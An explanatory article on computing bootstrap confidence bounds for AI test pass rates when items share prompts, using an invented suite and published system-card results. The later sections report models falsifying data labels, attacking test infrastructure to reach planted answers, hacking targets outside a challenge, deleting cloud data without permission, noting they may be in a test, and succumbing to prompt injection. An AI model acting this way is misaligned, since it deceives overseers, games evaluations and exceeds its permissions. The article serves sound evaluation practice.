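# Bootstrap Confidence Bounds for AI Test Results When Items Share Prompts

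## Pass rates, shared prompts and what a confidence bound promises

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and records how it does. The simplest result is a pass rate, the share of items the model passes, where an item is one question or task scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Developers cite pass rates when they decide whether a model is safe to release, but the test suites can be small because experts take a long time to build a realistic test of a dangerous skill. A pass rate from a small suite is an estimate, since another set of items written by the same people to the same plan would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval or bound is the usual way to state how different.

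The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, is one of the most flexible ways to compute such a bound. It repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the estimate varies between them. The plain bootstrap tends to give bounds that are too tight when the sample is small, and it fails in a different way when many items come from the same few prompts. Rudolf Beran's prepivoting addresses the small-sample problem by using further bootstrapping to correct the bounds. Composite likelihood, a method for dependent data, is relevant to the problem of shared prompts.

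### Items, prompts and attempts

A prompt is the text, scenario or source document that the model receives, and one prompt can have many items. For example, a long passage may come with a dozen comprehension questions. An evaluator may also run the model on the same prompt several times, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the result can change between attempts. Each scored attempt then counts as a separate item. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single attempts at a prompt with the majority verdict of twenty attempts. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, so a single attempt would have mislabelled about one prompt in thirteen.

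The meaning of a rate depends on whether the evaluator counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four of the prompts the model gave at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users see individual responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, out of 1,640, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

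### Why danger needs a ceiling and good behaviour a floor

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the "inability argument" that a system is safe because it does not cross certain capability thresholds. In a test of dangerous capability, a pass is the bad outcome, and a low measured pass rate is reassuring only if the true rate is also low. The argument therefore needs an upper confidence bound, a one-sided limit meant to lie above the true rate with a stated frequency. In a simple case from Kaur, a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, and the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

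Claims of good behaviour need the opposite limit, a lower bound. A developer who wants to call an agent reliable has to show that its success rate is not much below the test result. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses a one-sided 95% lower bound when a deployment requires a minimum success rate. The mathematics is the same in both directions, because subtracting a lower bound on the pass rate from 1 gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

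An upper bound on the success rate of single attempts does not by itself limit the risk of harm. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones and an agent that has failed ten attempts at each. They ask how many attempts the agent can make in deployment if the chance of it completing the whole task is to stay at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Their analytic bound allows 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the same test results justify only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

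### Coverage

The guarantee behind a confidence bound concerns what would happen if evaluators repeated the whole test thousands of times, each time drawing fresh prompts from the same population of possible prompts, writing new items for them, running the same model and computing a new bound. The true pass rate, meaning the rate over all the prompts the suite represents, would stay fixed while the bounds varied. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true rate or, for an upper bound, in which the bound is at or above it. The nominal level is the coverage a method is supposed to have, most often 95%. Undercoverage is actual coverage below the nominal level. It is the dangerous kind of error for a claim that a model can't do something, because the upper bound then falls below the true rate more often than the nominal level implies.

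The guarantee applies to the method, not to any single bound. An upper bound of 15% may or may not lie above the true rate, and the data cannot show which. Researchers can, however, measure a method's coverage by simulation. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, draws repeated samples from an artificial population with a known rate, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain that rate.

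It matters that the imagined repetitions use fresh prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper that brought standard survey methods to language-model testing, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for luck in which questions the test includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

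A safety claim nearly always concerns prompts nobody has tried yet, so the wider interval is the relevant one. But even that interval applies only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur points out that a clean result places no limit on the harm rate in deployment without a further assumption linking the test prompts to those users will send.

### Twelve prompts, 120 items

To illustrate the effect of shared prompts, we can imagine a suite that tests a dangerous capability with 12 prompts and 10 items per prompt.

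| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model passes 12 of 120 items, a pass rate of 10%. Seven of those passes come from prompt 9. Without that prompt, the model would have 5 passes in 110 items, or 4.5%. A new sample of twelve prompts might include no prompts like prompt 9, or two of them, and the pass rate would fall or rise accordingly.

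The textbook calculation does not account for this. For n independent items with pass rate p, the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/n, which here is 0.09/120 = 0.00075. Its square root, 2.7 percentage points, is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true pass rate over repeated tests. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an asymptotic interval, meaning that its justification holds only as the sample grows. For the suite, it runs from 4.6% to 15.4%.

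But the items are not independent. They form clusters, groups of items whose results are correlated because they share a prompt, scenario or source text. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. If ρ = 0, sharing a prompt makes no difference, and if ρ = 1, all ten items on a prompt have the same result, so nine of them are redundant.

The cost of clustering follows from a short calculation. Take k prompts with m items each, where every item has overall chance p of a pass, items on different prompts are independent, and any two items on the same prompt have correlation ρ. A single item has variance p(1−p). Two items on the same prompt have covariance ρp(1−p), and each prompt contains m(m−1) such pairs, counting both orders. The number of passes on one prompt therefore has variance

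m × p(1−p) + m(m−1) × ρp(1−p) = m × p(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

Adding up k independent prompts multiplies this by k, and turning the count into a rate divides it by (km)²:

variance of the pass rate = p(1−p)/(km) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that km independent items would have. The second is the design effect, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

D = 1 + (m−1)ρ.

The design effect, D, is the true variance of the pass rate divided by the variance it would have if all items were independent. Dividing the item count by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

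We can estimate D for the suite from the table. The twelve prompt-level pass rates (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) have a sample variance of 0.04. The overall pass rate is their average, so its variance is 0.04/12 = 0.00333, compared with 0.00075 from the textbook formula. The ratio of these variances, 4.44, is the estimate of D. Solving 4.44 = 1 + 9ρ gives ρ of about 0.38, and the effective sample size is 120/4.44, or about 27. Interval width grows with the square root of D, so an interval that accounts for shared prompts is about 2.1 times as wide as the textbook one, with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. The analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ, which Anglin uses, is 0.37, which gives an effective sample size of 28.

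These figures are uncertain. Removing prompt 9 lowers the estimated design effect from 4.44 to 1.09, which would mean almost no clustering. Twelve prompts, one of them extreme, are too few to estimate ρ precisely. The asymptotic interval is also unreliable, because with the corrected standard error it runs from −1.3% to 21.3%, and a pass rate cannot be negative. The effective sample size of 27 is not a count of real trials. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Anglin does use it in simpler interval formulas, with a further allowance for the small number of clusters.

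The invented suite's design effect, D, is not unusual for a real test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. Its ρ was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its design effect is near 40, so its effective sample size is about 130. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the design effect widens the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

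Adding more items to the same prompts does little to increase the effective sample size. As m grows, it approaches a ceiling of k/ρ, about 31 for the suite. A hundred items on each of the twelve prompts would raise it only from 27 to 31, whereas 120 prompts with one item each would give 120. Miller reaches a similar result for repeated attempts. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and further attempts can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

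The design effect applies to the pass rate of one model. Using the same prompts for two models helps when comparing them, as *Who Gets Named* also notes. A hard prompt is often hard for both, so much of the random variation from the choice of prompts cancels out of the difference between their pass rates.

### The ordinary bootstrap

Formulas like those above require a known expression for the variance and assume that the estimate roughly follows a bell curve. The bootstrap replaces both requirements with computation. The ordinary bootstrap works as follows for the suite.

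1. Put the 120 recorded results, 12 passes and 108 fails, into one pool.
2. Draw a result at random, note it and put it back. Do this 120 times. The outcome is a resample, in which some of the original results appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the pass rate of the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 pass rates. Their standard deviation estimates the standard error.
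6. Read off the 250th and the 9,750th. These are the ends of the 95% percentile interval, the middle 95% of the resampled rates. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, read off the 9,500th.

We can't draw new suites from the population of prompts, so we draw new samples from the data instead, hoping that the resampled rates scatter around 10% much as real estimates scatter around the true rate.

For the suite, the percentile interval runs from about 5% to 16%, the upper bound is about 15%, and the standard error is 2.7 points. These results match those from the textbook formula. Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and it does add little for a plain average of many independent items. But items in this suite share prompts, so the match is a warning sign that the ordinary bootstrap assumes independence just as the formula does. Step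 2 draws items one at a time, so it treats the seven passes on prompt 9 as unrelated events and cannot produce a suite in which that prompt is absent or appears twice.

The percentile interval can be too short even when observations are independent. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) calls it "quick-and-dirty" and warns of this problem in small samples, using an example with ten observations. The suite has 120 items, but only its twelve prompts are independent, so the relevant sample is also small.

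## How developers and evaluators report results from small test suites

To work out the design effect for a published result, a reader needs to know how many prompts the suite has, how many attempts the model made at each, and whether the error bar allows for luck in the choice of prompts. AI companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how it behaved in testing. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, on September 1, 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. In November, Anthropic announced an upgrade to its model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

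Both September cards include tests in which, as in the invented suite, a model repeatedly attempts a limited number of scenarios. Outside evaluators ran three of the tests below, and OpenAI published the results.

| Test | Published by | Prompts or scenarios | Attempts | Result | Interval described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 exploits | Anthropic | 50 crash categories | 5 each | 245 of 250 succeeded | None |
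| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 41 software flaws | 10 each | 222 of 410 succeeded | None |
| Long-form virology | Anthropic | 2 tasks | Not stated | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 | None |
| DNA screening evasion | Anthropic | 10 pathogens | Not stated | All criteria met for 1 of 10 | 95% bootstrap, resampling unit not stated |
| Known jailbreaks | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Refusal rates | 95%, method not stated |
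| Gray Swan prompt injection | OpenAI | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% estimated attack success | None |
| UK AISI supply-chain attacks | OpenAI | Not stated | 499 and 500 in total | 60 and 2 attacks | None |
| Apollo label falsification | OpenAI | 1 simulated task | 10,000 | 17 falsifications | None |

None of the passages that describe these tests mentions clustering, though the companies may still have allowed for it. The label "bootstrap 95% CI" doesn't show whether the analyst resampled whole pathogens, which gives a sound interval, or individual trials, which makes the interval too narrow. Where an interval is missing, the company may have calculated one for internal use and left it out.

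### Totals without a breakdown

In the Firefox test, the model tries to turn known crashes in version 147 of the browser into working attacks. Each run starts from one of 50 crash categories, and Anthropic runs each category five times. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of the 250 runs (98.0%). An earlier model, Mythos 5, succeeded in 221 (88.4%), and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 (52.4%).

The five failures of Mythos 5.1 could all come from one category that the model cannot exploit, or from five categories that it exploits four times out of five. Clustering by category gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The textbook formula for 250 independent runs also gives 0.9. Anthropic's account of the test has no breakdown by category, so a reader can't tell which standard error is right.

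Correlation between runs in the same category matters more when two models' scores are close. Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 36 points, which is more than four standard errors even if all five runs on a category always have the same result. Mythos 5.1 leads Mythos 5 by 9.6 points, which is 4.3 standard errors if all runs are independent but only 1.9 if the runs within each category always agree. The true figure is somewhere between the two. Since both models were tested on the same 50 categories, a paired comparison would probably strengthen the case for a real difference.

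Even 50 may overstate the number of independent units. The task includes surveying the available crashes and picking one to develop into an exploit. If runs that start from different categories use the same easily exploited bug, their results are also correlated, and resampling categories would still leave the interval too narrow.

ExploitBench has fewer scenarios and more attempts at each. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. On each flaw the model makes five ordinary attempts and five in which the test software tells it to keep trying if it stops early. Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin would be about ±5 points. With the invented suite's intraclass correlation of 0.38 it would be about ±10, and if all ten runs on each flaw had the same result it would be about ±15. Anthropic does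 not report the correlation, so the margin could be anywhere between ±5 and ±15 points.

Items with different prompts can still share source material. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test has roughly 830 entry points, places where test software feeds input into a program. They come from 228 open-source projects, an average of between three and four per project. A model that understands one project's code well may find flaws through several of its entry points. This test is much larger than the others, but the number of projects may be a better guide to its precision than the number of entry points.

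### Narrow gaps and fixed thresholds

The OSS-Fuzz results also show that a gap between two small counts can be weak evidence of a real difference. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5, and Anthropic describes this as a step up from both. If we treat the successes as independent, the gap of 13 over Opus 5 is nearly three standard errors, but the gap of 4 over Mythos 5 is less than one. Comparing Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 target by target does not make their gap convincing either, assuming one trial per target. Even if Mythos 5.1 had succeeded on all 13 of its predecessor's targets and on four more, a difference at least that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight between two equally able models.

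OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from an even narrower gap. Its card has a table of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, in simulated workplaces. For GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate was 3.4% without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation and 3.0% with it. OpenAI says the policy reduced the rate further, but it gives neither intervals nor the number of tasks. With independent samples, a gap of 0.4 points would need about 15,000 tasks in each condition to reach 1.96 standard errors. Running the same tasks in both conditions could lower that number considerably. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the same policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, a gap that would be convincing with only a few hundred independent tasks.

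When a company compares a result with a fixed threshold, a small error can change the verdict. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks as a notable capability. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks, which test whether a model can design the process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Without the number of runs or an interval, nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.81 differs reliably from 0.79. The uncertainty did little harm here, since a score above the threshold calls for more caution and Anthropic applied its safeguards for models that may help people make known weapons. If the model had scored 0.79, an upper confidence bound would have mattered most, because the true score could easily have been above the threshold.

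Intervals based on resampling test items do not capture all the variation in scores. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Opus 5 scored 0.59 with the old software and 0.55 with the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful, and all four scores are far above the expert average of 0.221. But shifts of 0.03 to 0.04 after a software update are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58.

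### One standard error, or 95%

The few intervals in the table above are 95% intervals, but AI companies often use shorter error bars. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, informally surveyed recent charts and leaderboards and found that nearly all the error bars showed one standard error on either side of the estimate (*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, 2026). Google DeepMind, for example, reported the accuracy of a mathematics system this way.

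If the estimate roughly follows a bell curve and the standard error is correct, a bar of ±1 standard error contains the true value about 68% of the time. A 95% interval is almost twice as long. Readers who treat the ±1 bar as the full range of plausible values will be wrong about one time in three, and more often if the standard error ignores shared prompts. For the invented suite, the textbook standard error gives a bar from 7.3% to 12.7%. If the clustered standard error of 5.8 points is right, bars computed this way contain the true value only about 36% of the time.

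Short bars also mislead readers who compare models by checking for overlap. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and independent results, and their ±1 standard error bars just touch. The estimates are then two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the gap is only 1.4 of its own standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time, which makes checking ±1 bars for overlap a lax test. When two 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%, as Arawjo notes, so checking those for overlap is a strict test.

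Many charts do not label their error bars. Arawjo found that the data company Scale AI gave results as a mean plus or minus an unexplained number, and that Anthropic labelled some benchmark charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Arawjo objects that readers can't tell from this label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. If "within problems" means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the set of problems fixed, the bars also omit random variation from the choice of problems and reflect only variation in the model's answers.

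To apply that method to the invented suite, we draw ten results with replacement from each prompt's own ten. Seven of the twelve prompts have no passes, so their resampled results never change and they add nothing to the variance. For a prompt with pass rate pᵢ, the variance is pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/10. Adding these up and dividing by 12² gives 0.00044, or a standard error of 2.1 points. This is lower than even the textbook 2.7, and much lower than 5.8, but it is correct only for a question about these twelve prompts.

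Anthropic's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. To get the interval, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Dropping whole benchmarks rather than individual questions is a sensible way to allow for the correlation between questions on the same benchmark.

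However, the spread between 80% subsets understates the sampling error. For a plain average of many independent benchmarks, the averages of random subsets containing a fraction f of them vary around the full average with (1−f)/f times the ordinary sampling variance. With f = 0.8 this factor is a quarter, so the standard deviation is half as large as it should be. The index comes from a fitted model, so the ratio may not be exactly a half, but an interval taken straight from the refits is probably much too narrow. The chart's caption does not mention any rescaling. Even as it stands, the interval easily includes the scores of Mythos 5 (159.46) and Opus 5 (160.73).

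The evaluator METR is an exception in Arawjo's survey. Its charts of time horizons, which measure how long a task AI models can complete, were the only ones Arawjo came across that used clearly labelled 95% intervals as error bars. The wider research literature is no better than the companies. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks included any statistical test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that the statistical tools already exist but adoption is uneven.

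### Thousands of runs, few scenarios

Evaluators can run a model thousands of times on one scenario, which makes the item count look impressive. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If the runs are independent repetitions of that task, Astra's rate on this task is known quite precisely, with an exact 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.27%.

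We know much less about how often it would do so on other tasks. With one scenario, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ were just 0.1, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to ten independent trials for a claim about scenarios of this kind. We cannot estimate ρ from a single scenario, because there is nothing to compare it with. Apollo was also cautious about the low rates of misbehaviour across its six test environments, for reasons other than sample size. It had only three days for testing, and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

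In another test, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut, a second copy of the answer that the model could reach only by attacking part of the test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted services and therefore "provides limited evidence about other tasks". OpenAI does not give the number of runs, but this caution about clustering applies regardless, because more runs would still cover only two services.

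The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. If the samples are independent, an exact 95% upper bound on the second rate is about 1.3%. OpenAI publishes the counts needed for this calculation, but not the number of different challenges the samples came from. If there were only a few, the bound for new challenges should be higher.

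Prompt injection tests add a complication because they may combine several attempts into one score. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged across the harmful behaviours tested, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

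Very different success rates per attempt could produce an average of 8.5%. A single attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time if every behaviour were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but 8.5% of the time if attempts always succeeded on 8.5% of the behaviours and never on the rest. The precision of the average depends on how many distinct behaviours there are and how much they differ, and OpenAI gives neither figure alongside the result.

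Larger samples drawn from real work can have clusters too. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The monitor flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a drop of 53%. If we treat the flags as independent, a 95% interval for the drop runs from about 30% to 69%. But tasks from one employee or project may resemble each other, and several flags could have a common cause. That would widen the interval, though Astra would probably still come out ahead with a moderate amount of clustering.

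A rate like this also depends on what the monitor catches. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and calls the resulting rates "lower-bound estimates" because the monitor may miss some cases. A lower confidence bound is different because it accounts for luck in the sample but not for the monitor's errors. Missed cases lower the measured rate, but it can still be above the true rate if the sample happened to include unusually tempting tasks.

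### Counting prompts instead of responses

Some researchers treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) studies why a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, and another model judged its answers. Nadaf uses the prompt cluster as the unit of inference because responses to the same prompt are correlated, and "treating them as independent would inflate every sample size". Nadaf reports both versions of a result when the choice of unit changes it.

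In the paper's main result, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on bad advice, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. The 2,100 answers came from only 83 prompts. The textbook formula for 2,100 independent answers would give an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. Squaring the ratio of the widths gives an implied design effect of about 12, which means the 2,100 answers gave about as much information as 175 independent ones.

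The uneven design is partly responsible. Each of three training runs produced 50 answers to each of eight prompts and four to each of the other 75, so the eight prompts supply 57% of all the answers. When clusters differ in size, a common approximation replaces m in the design-effect formula with Σm²/Σm, an average that gives large clusters more weight, where m is now the number of answers to each prompt. Here that average is about 91. Because a few prompts supply most of the answers, an intraclass correlation of only about 0.12 is enough to produce a design effect of 12, much lower than the correlation in the invented suite.

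Nadaf also describes how the choice of prompts affected the results of Betley and colleagues, who discovered the same phenomenon in 2025. They found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Because the eight were selected, the gap is larger than random sampling alone would likely produce. It is still a good reason to state every rate together with the set of prompts used, as Nadaf does.

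Official guidance on these matters is beginning to appear. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. In separate advice on cheating in AI evaluations, it encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or data on a representative subset of tasks if the rest must stay secret. If they can't share even that, it suggests publishing the run configuration and the method for reviewing transcripts. NIST's example is SWE-bench, a programming test whose public logs let outsiders later measure how much a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

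The same openness would help with error bars, even without transcripts. An outsider can estimate the design effect from the number of passes and attempts on each prompt. For the invented suite, a developer could publish twelve pass counts without revealing the text of any prompt.

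## Deciding what to resample

An error bar describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the test, which they could do in more than one way. The evaluator of the invented suite could rerun the same 120 items, write ten new items for each of the same twelve prompts, or start over with twelve new prompts of the same kind. Each kind of repetition has its own error bar. Anyone computing a bound has to choose the kind of repetition first, because it determines what the bootstrap should redraw.

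### Three ways to repeat a test

If the evaluator reruns the same suite, only the model's output can change. If the ten items on each prompt are different questions and the model answered each one once, the results can't show how much its answers vary from run to run. The standard error could be anywhere from zero, if the model always gives the same answers, to about 2.1 percentage points, if all ten items on a prompt have the same chance of a pass. To estimate it, the evaluator has to run each item several times and resample the attempts within each item.

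With new items on the same prompts, the result varies with which items are chosen. The within-prompt bootstrap from the previous section accounts for this variation, with a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% upper bound of about 13%. With new prompts, the result also depends on whether the suite happens to include a prompt like prompt 9. Resampling whole prompts accounts for this too, which raises the standard error to 5.5 points and the upper bound to about 20%.

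| Repetition | What changes | What to resample | Standard error | 95% upper bound | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same suite again | Model output | Attempts at each item | 0 to 2.1 points | 10% to 13% | A software update changed the score on this suite |
| New items, same prompts | Output and items | Items within each prompt | 2.1 points | 13% | The model rarely succeeds in these twelve scenarios |
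| New prompts of the same kind | Output, items and prompts | Whole prompts | 5.5 points | 20% | The model rarely succeeds at this kind of task |

The ordinary bootstrap, which pools all 120 results, gave 2.7 points and a bound of 15%. This is wrong for all three. It is much too narrow for new prompts, and too wide for the same twelve prompts because it lets the number of items from each prompt vary. NIST reports a similar mismatch for tests without clusters. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

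The middle row of the table is appropriate when the prompts cover everything the claim is about, such as when a regulator names twelve dangerous procedures and the suite has one prompt for each. Most safety claims are broader than the set of prompts tested, so they require the last row.

Two tests with the same score can differ in how much that score would change if they were repeated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's summary, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) split the variance of test results into a part between questions and a part within them. The summary compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each task. On "Penguins in a Table", the models were fairly consistent on any one question, but some questions were much harder than others. "Formal Fallacies"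 showed the opposite pattern. Rerunning the same questions would therefore change the "Penguins in a Table" score less. With new questions and one attempt at each, the two scores would vary about equally, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a randomly chosen question depends only on the overall pass rate.

Some researchers report intervals for two targets from the same data. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resamples the examples within each task to get an interval for that task's score. For the average across tasks, it resamples whole tasks to see how much the average depends on which tasks are in the suite. The average depends heavily on that choice. The model TGTree came first in 52% of the task resamples and the baseline Pause-2 in 42%, but removing the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ changed these figures to 27% and 67%.

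### The highest level drawn at random

The cluster bootstrap, which produced the last row of the table, changes only one step of the ordinary bootstrap:

1. Draw a prompt at random from the twelve, take all ten of its results, and put it back. Do this twelve times.
2. Compute the pass rate of the resulting 120 results.
3. Repeat many times and read off the standard deviation and percentiles as before.

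Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, this method can leave out prompt 9 or draw it more than once, and its 95% percentile interval is wider, from about 2% to 23%.

The method resamples whole prompts and never redraws individual items, because the pass rate observed on each prompt already reflects the prompt's difficulty, the luck of which items it has, and chance in the model's output. The spread between the twelve observed rates therefore includes all three sources of variation. The data are nested, since each item belongs to only one prompt. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, describe resampling only the outer level as common practice for nested data.

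The variance formula shows why prompts matter most. If σ_b² is the variance between the true pass rates of different prompts and σ_w² is the variance of results within a prompt, then for k prompts with m items each

variance of the pass rate = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km).

For the suite, the two terms are about 0.00284 and 0.00049, so the choice of prompts accounts for 85% of the variance. Only adding prompts can shrink the first term, since adding items shrinks only the second. The bootstrap therefore has to resample at the highest level that would be drawn anew if the test were repeated.

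The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage. After drawing twelve prompts, it draws ten items with replacement from each prompt's results. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, recommend the method for recordings of many neurons from a few animals, where the animals correspond to prompts and the neurons to items. They advise choosing the resampling scheme that comes closest to physically repeating the experiment hundreds of times.

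Redrawing items in a second stage counts their random variation twice, because the prompts' observed pass rates already include it. This is true even though the rule above seems to favour redrawing items, since a new suite would have new ones. For the invented suite, the extra variance is about 13% of the correct total. The cluster bootstrap's variance is too small, because with k clusters it is only (k−1)/k of the correct value, here 11/12. The hierarchical bootstrap gives 5.9 points and the cluster bootstrap gives 5.5, compared with 5.8 from the direct formula.

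With few prompts, these errors can partly cancel, which makes the hierarchical bootstrap a reasonable choice. How much it overstates the variance depends on the number of items per prompt. At the suite's intraclass correlation of 0.38, the second stage adds about 22% to the variance with two items per prompt but only 3% with fifty. This fits Anglin's simulations, in which the hierarchical version was too cautious when each study participant had written only a few texts, and more accurate than the cluster version when each had written a moderate number.

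Evaluators should resample the highest level that was *drawn at random*, which may not be the highest level in the data. If a developer decides in advance to test fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and makes claims only about those three, the categories are fixed. The evaluator should then resample prompts separately within each category so that every resample keeps the same mix. If the developer wants to make a claim about harmful requests in general, the three categories become a very small sample.

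Evaluators often have several plausible levels to choose from. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes the consequences of a wrong choice. Clustering at too fine a level leaves out real correlation, and a larger sample does not fix this. Clustering at too coarse a level makes intervals longer than necessary, and standard errors also tend to be too small when only a few clusters remain. One rule of thumb they discuss, which they call conservative, is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. Being conservative is acceptable in a bound on a dangerous capability. The choice has to be right at the start, because prepivoting uses the same unit that the evaluator chose.

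### Attempts, rewordings and templates

The simplest nested design is a set of tasks with several attempts at each. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave agents fifteen data-processing tasks and ran each task five times per condition. With access to tools, one fairly small model passed 80% of its 75 attempts. The 95% margin would be about ±9 points if the attempts were independent, but about ±20 if all five attempts at a task always agreed. The researchers clustered their statistical comparisons by task. *RideWay* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, likewise computes its leaderboard intervals by resampling 14 tasks instead of individual trials.

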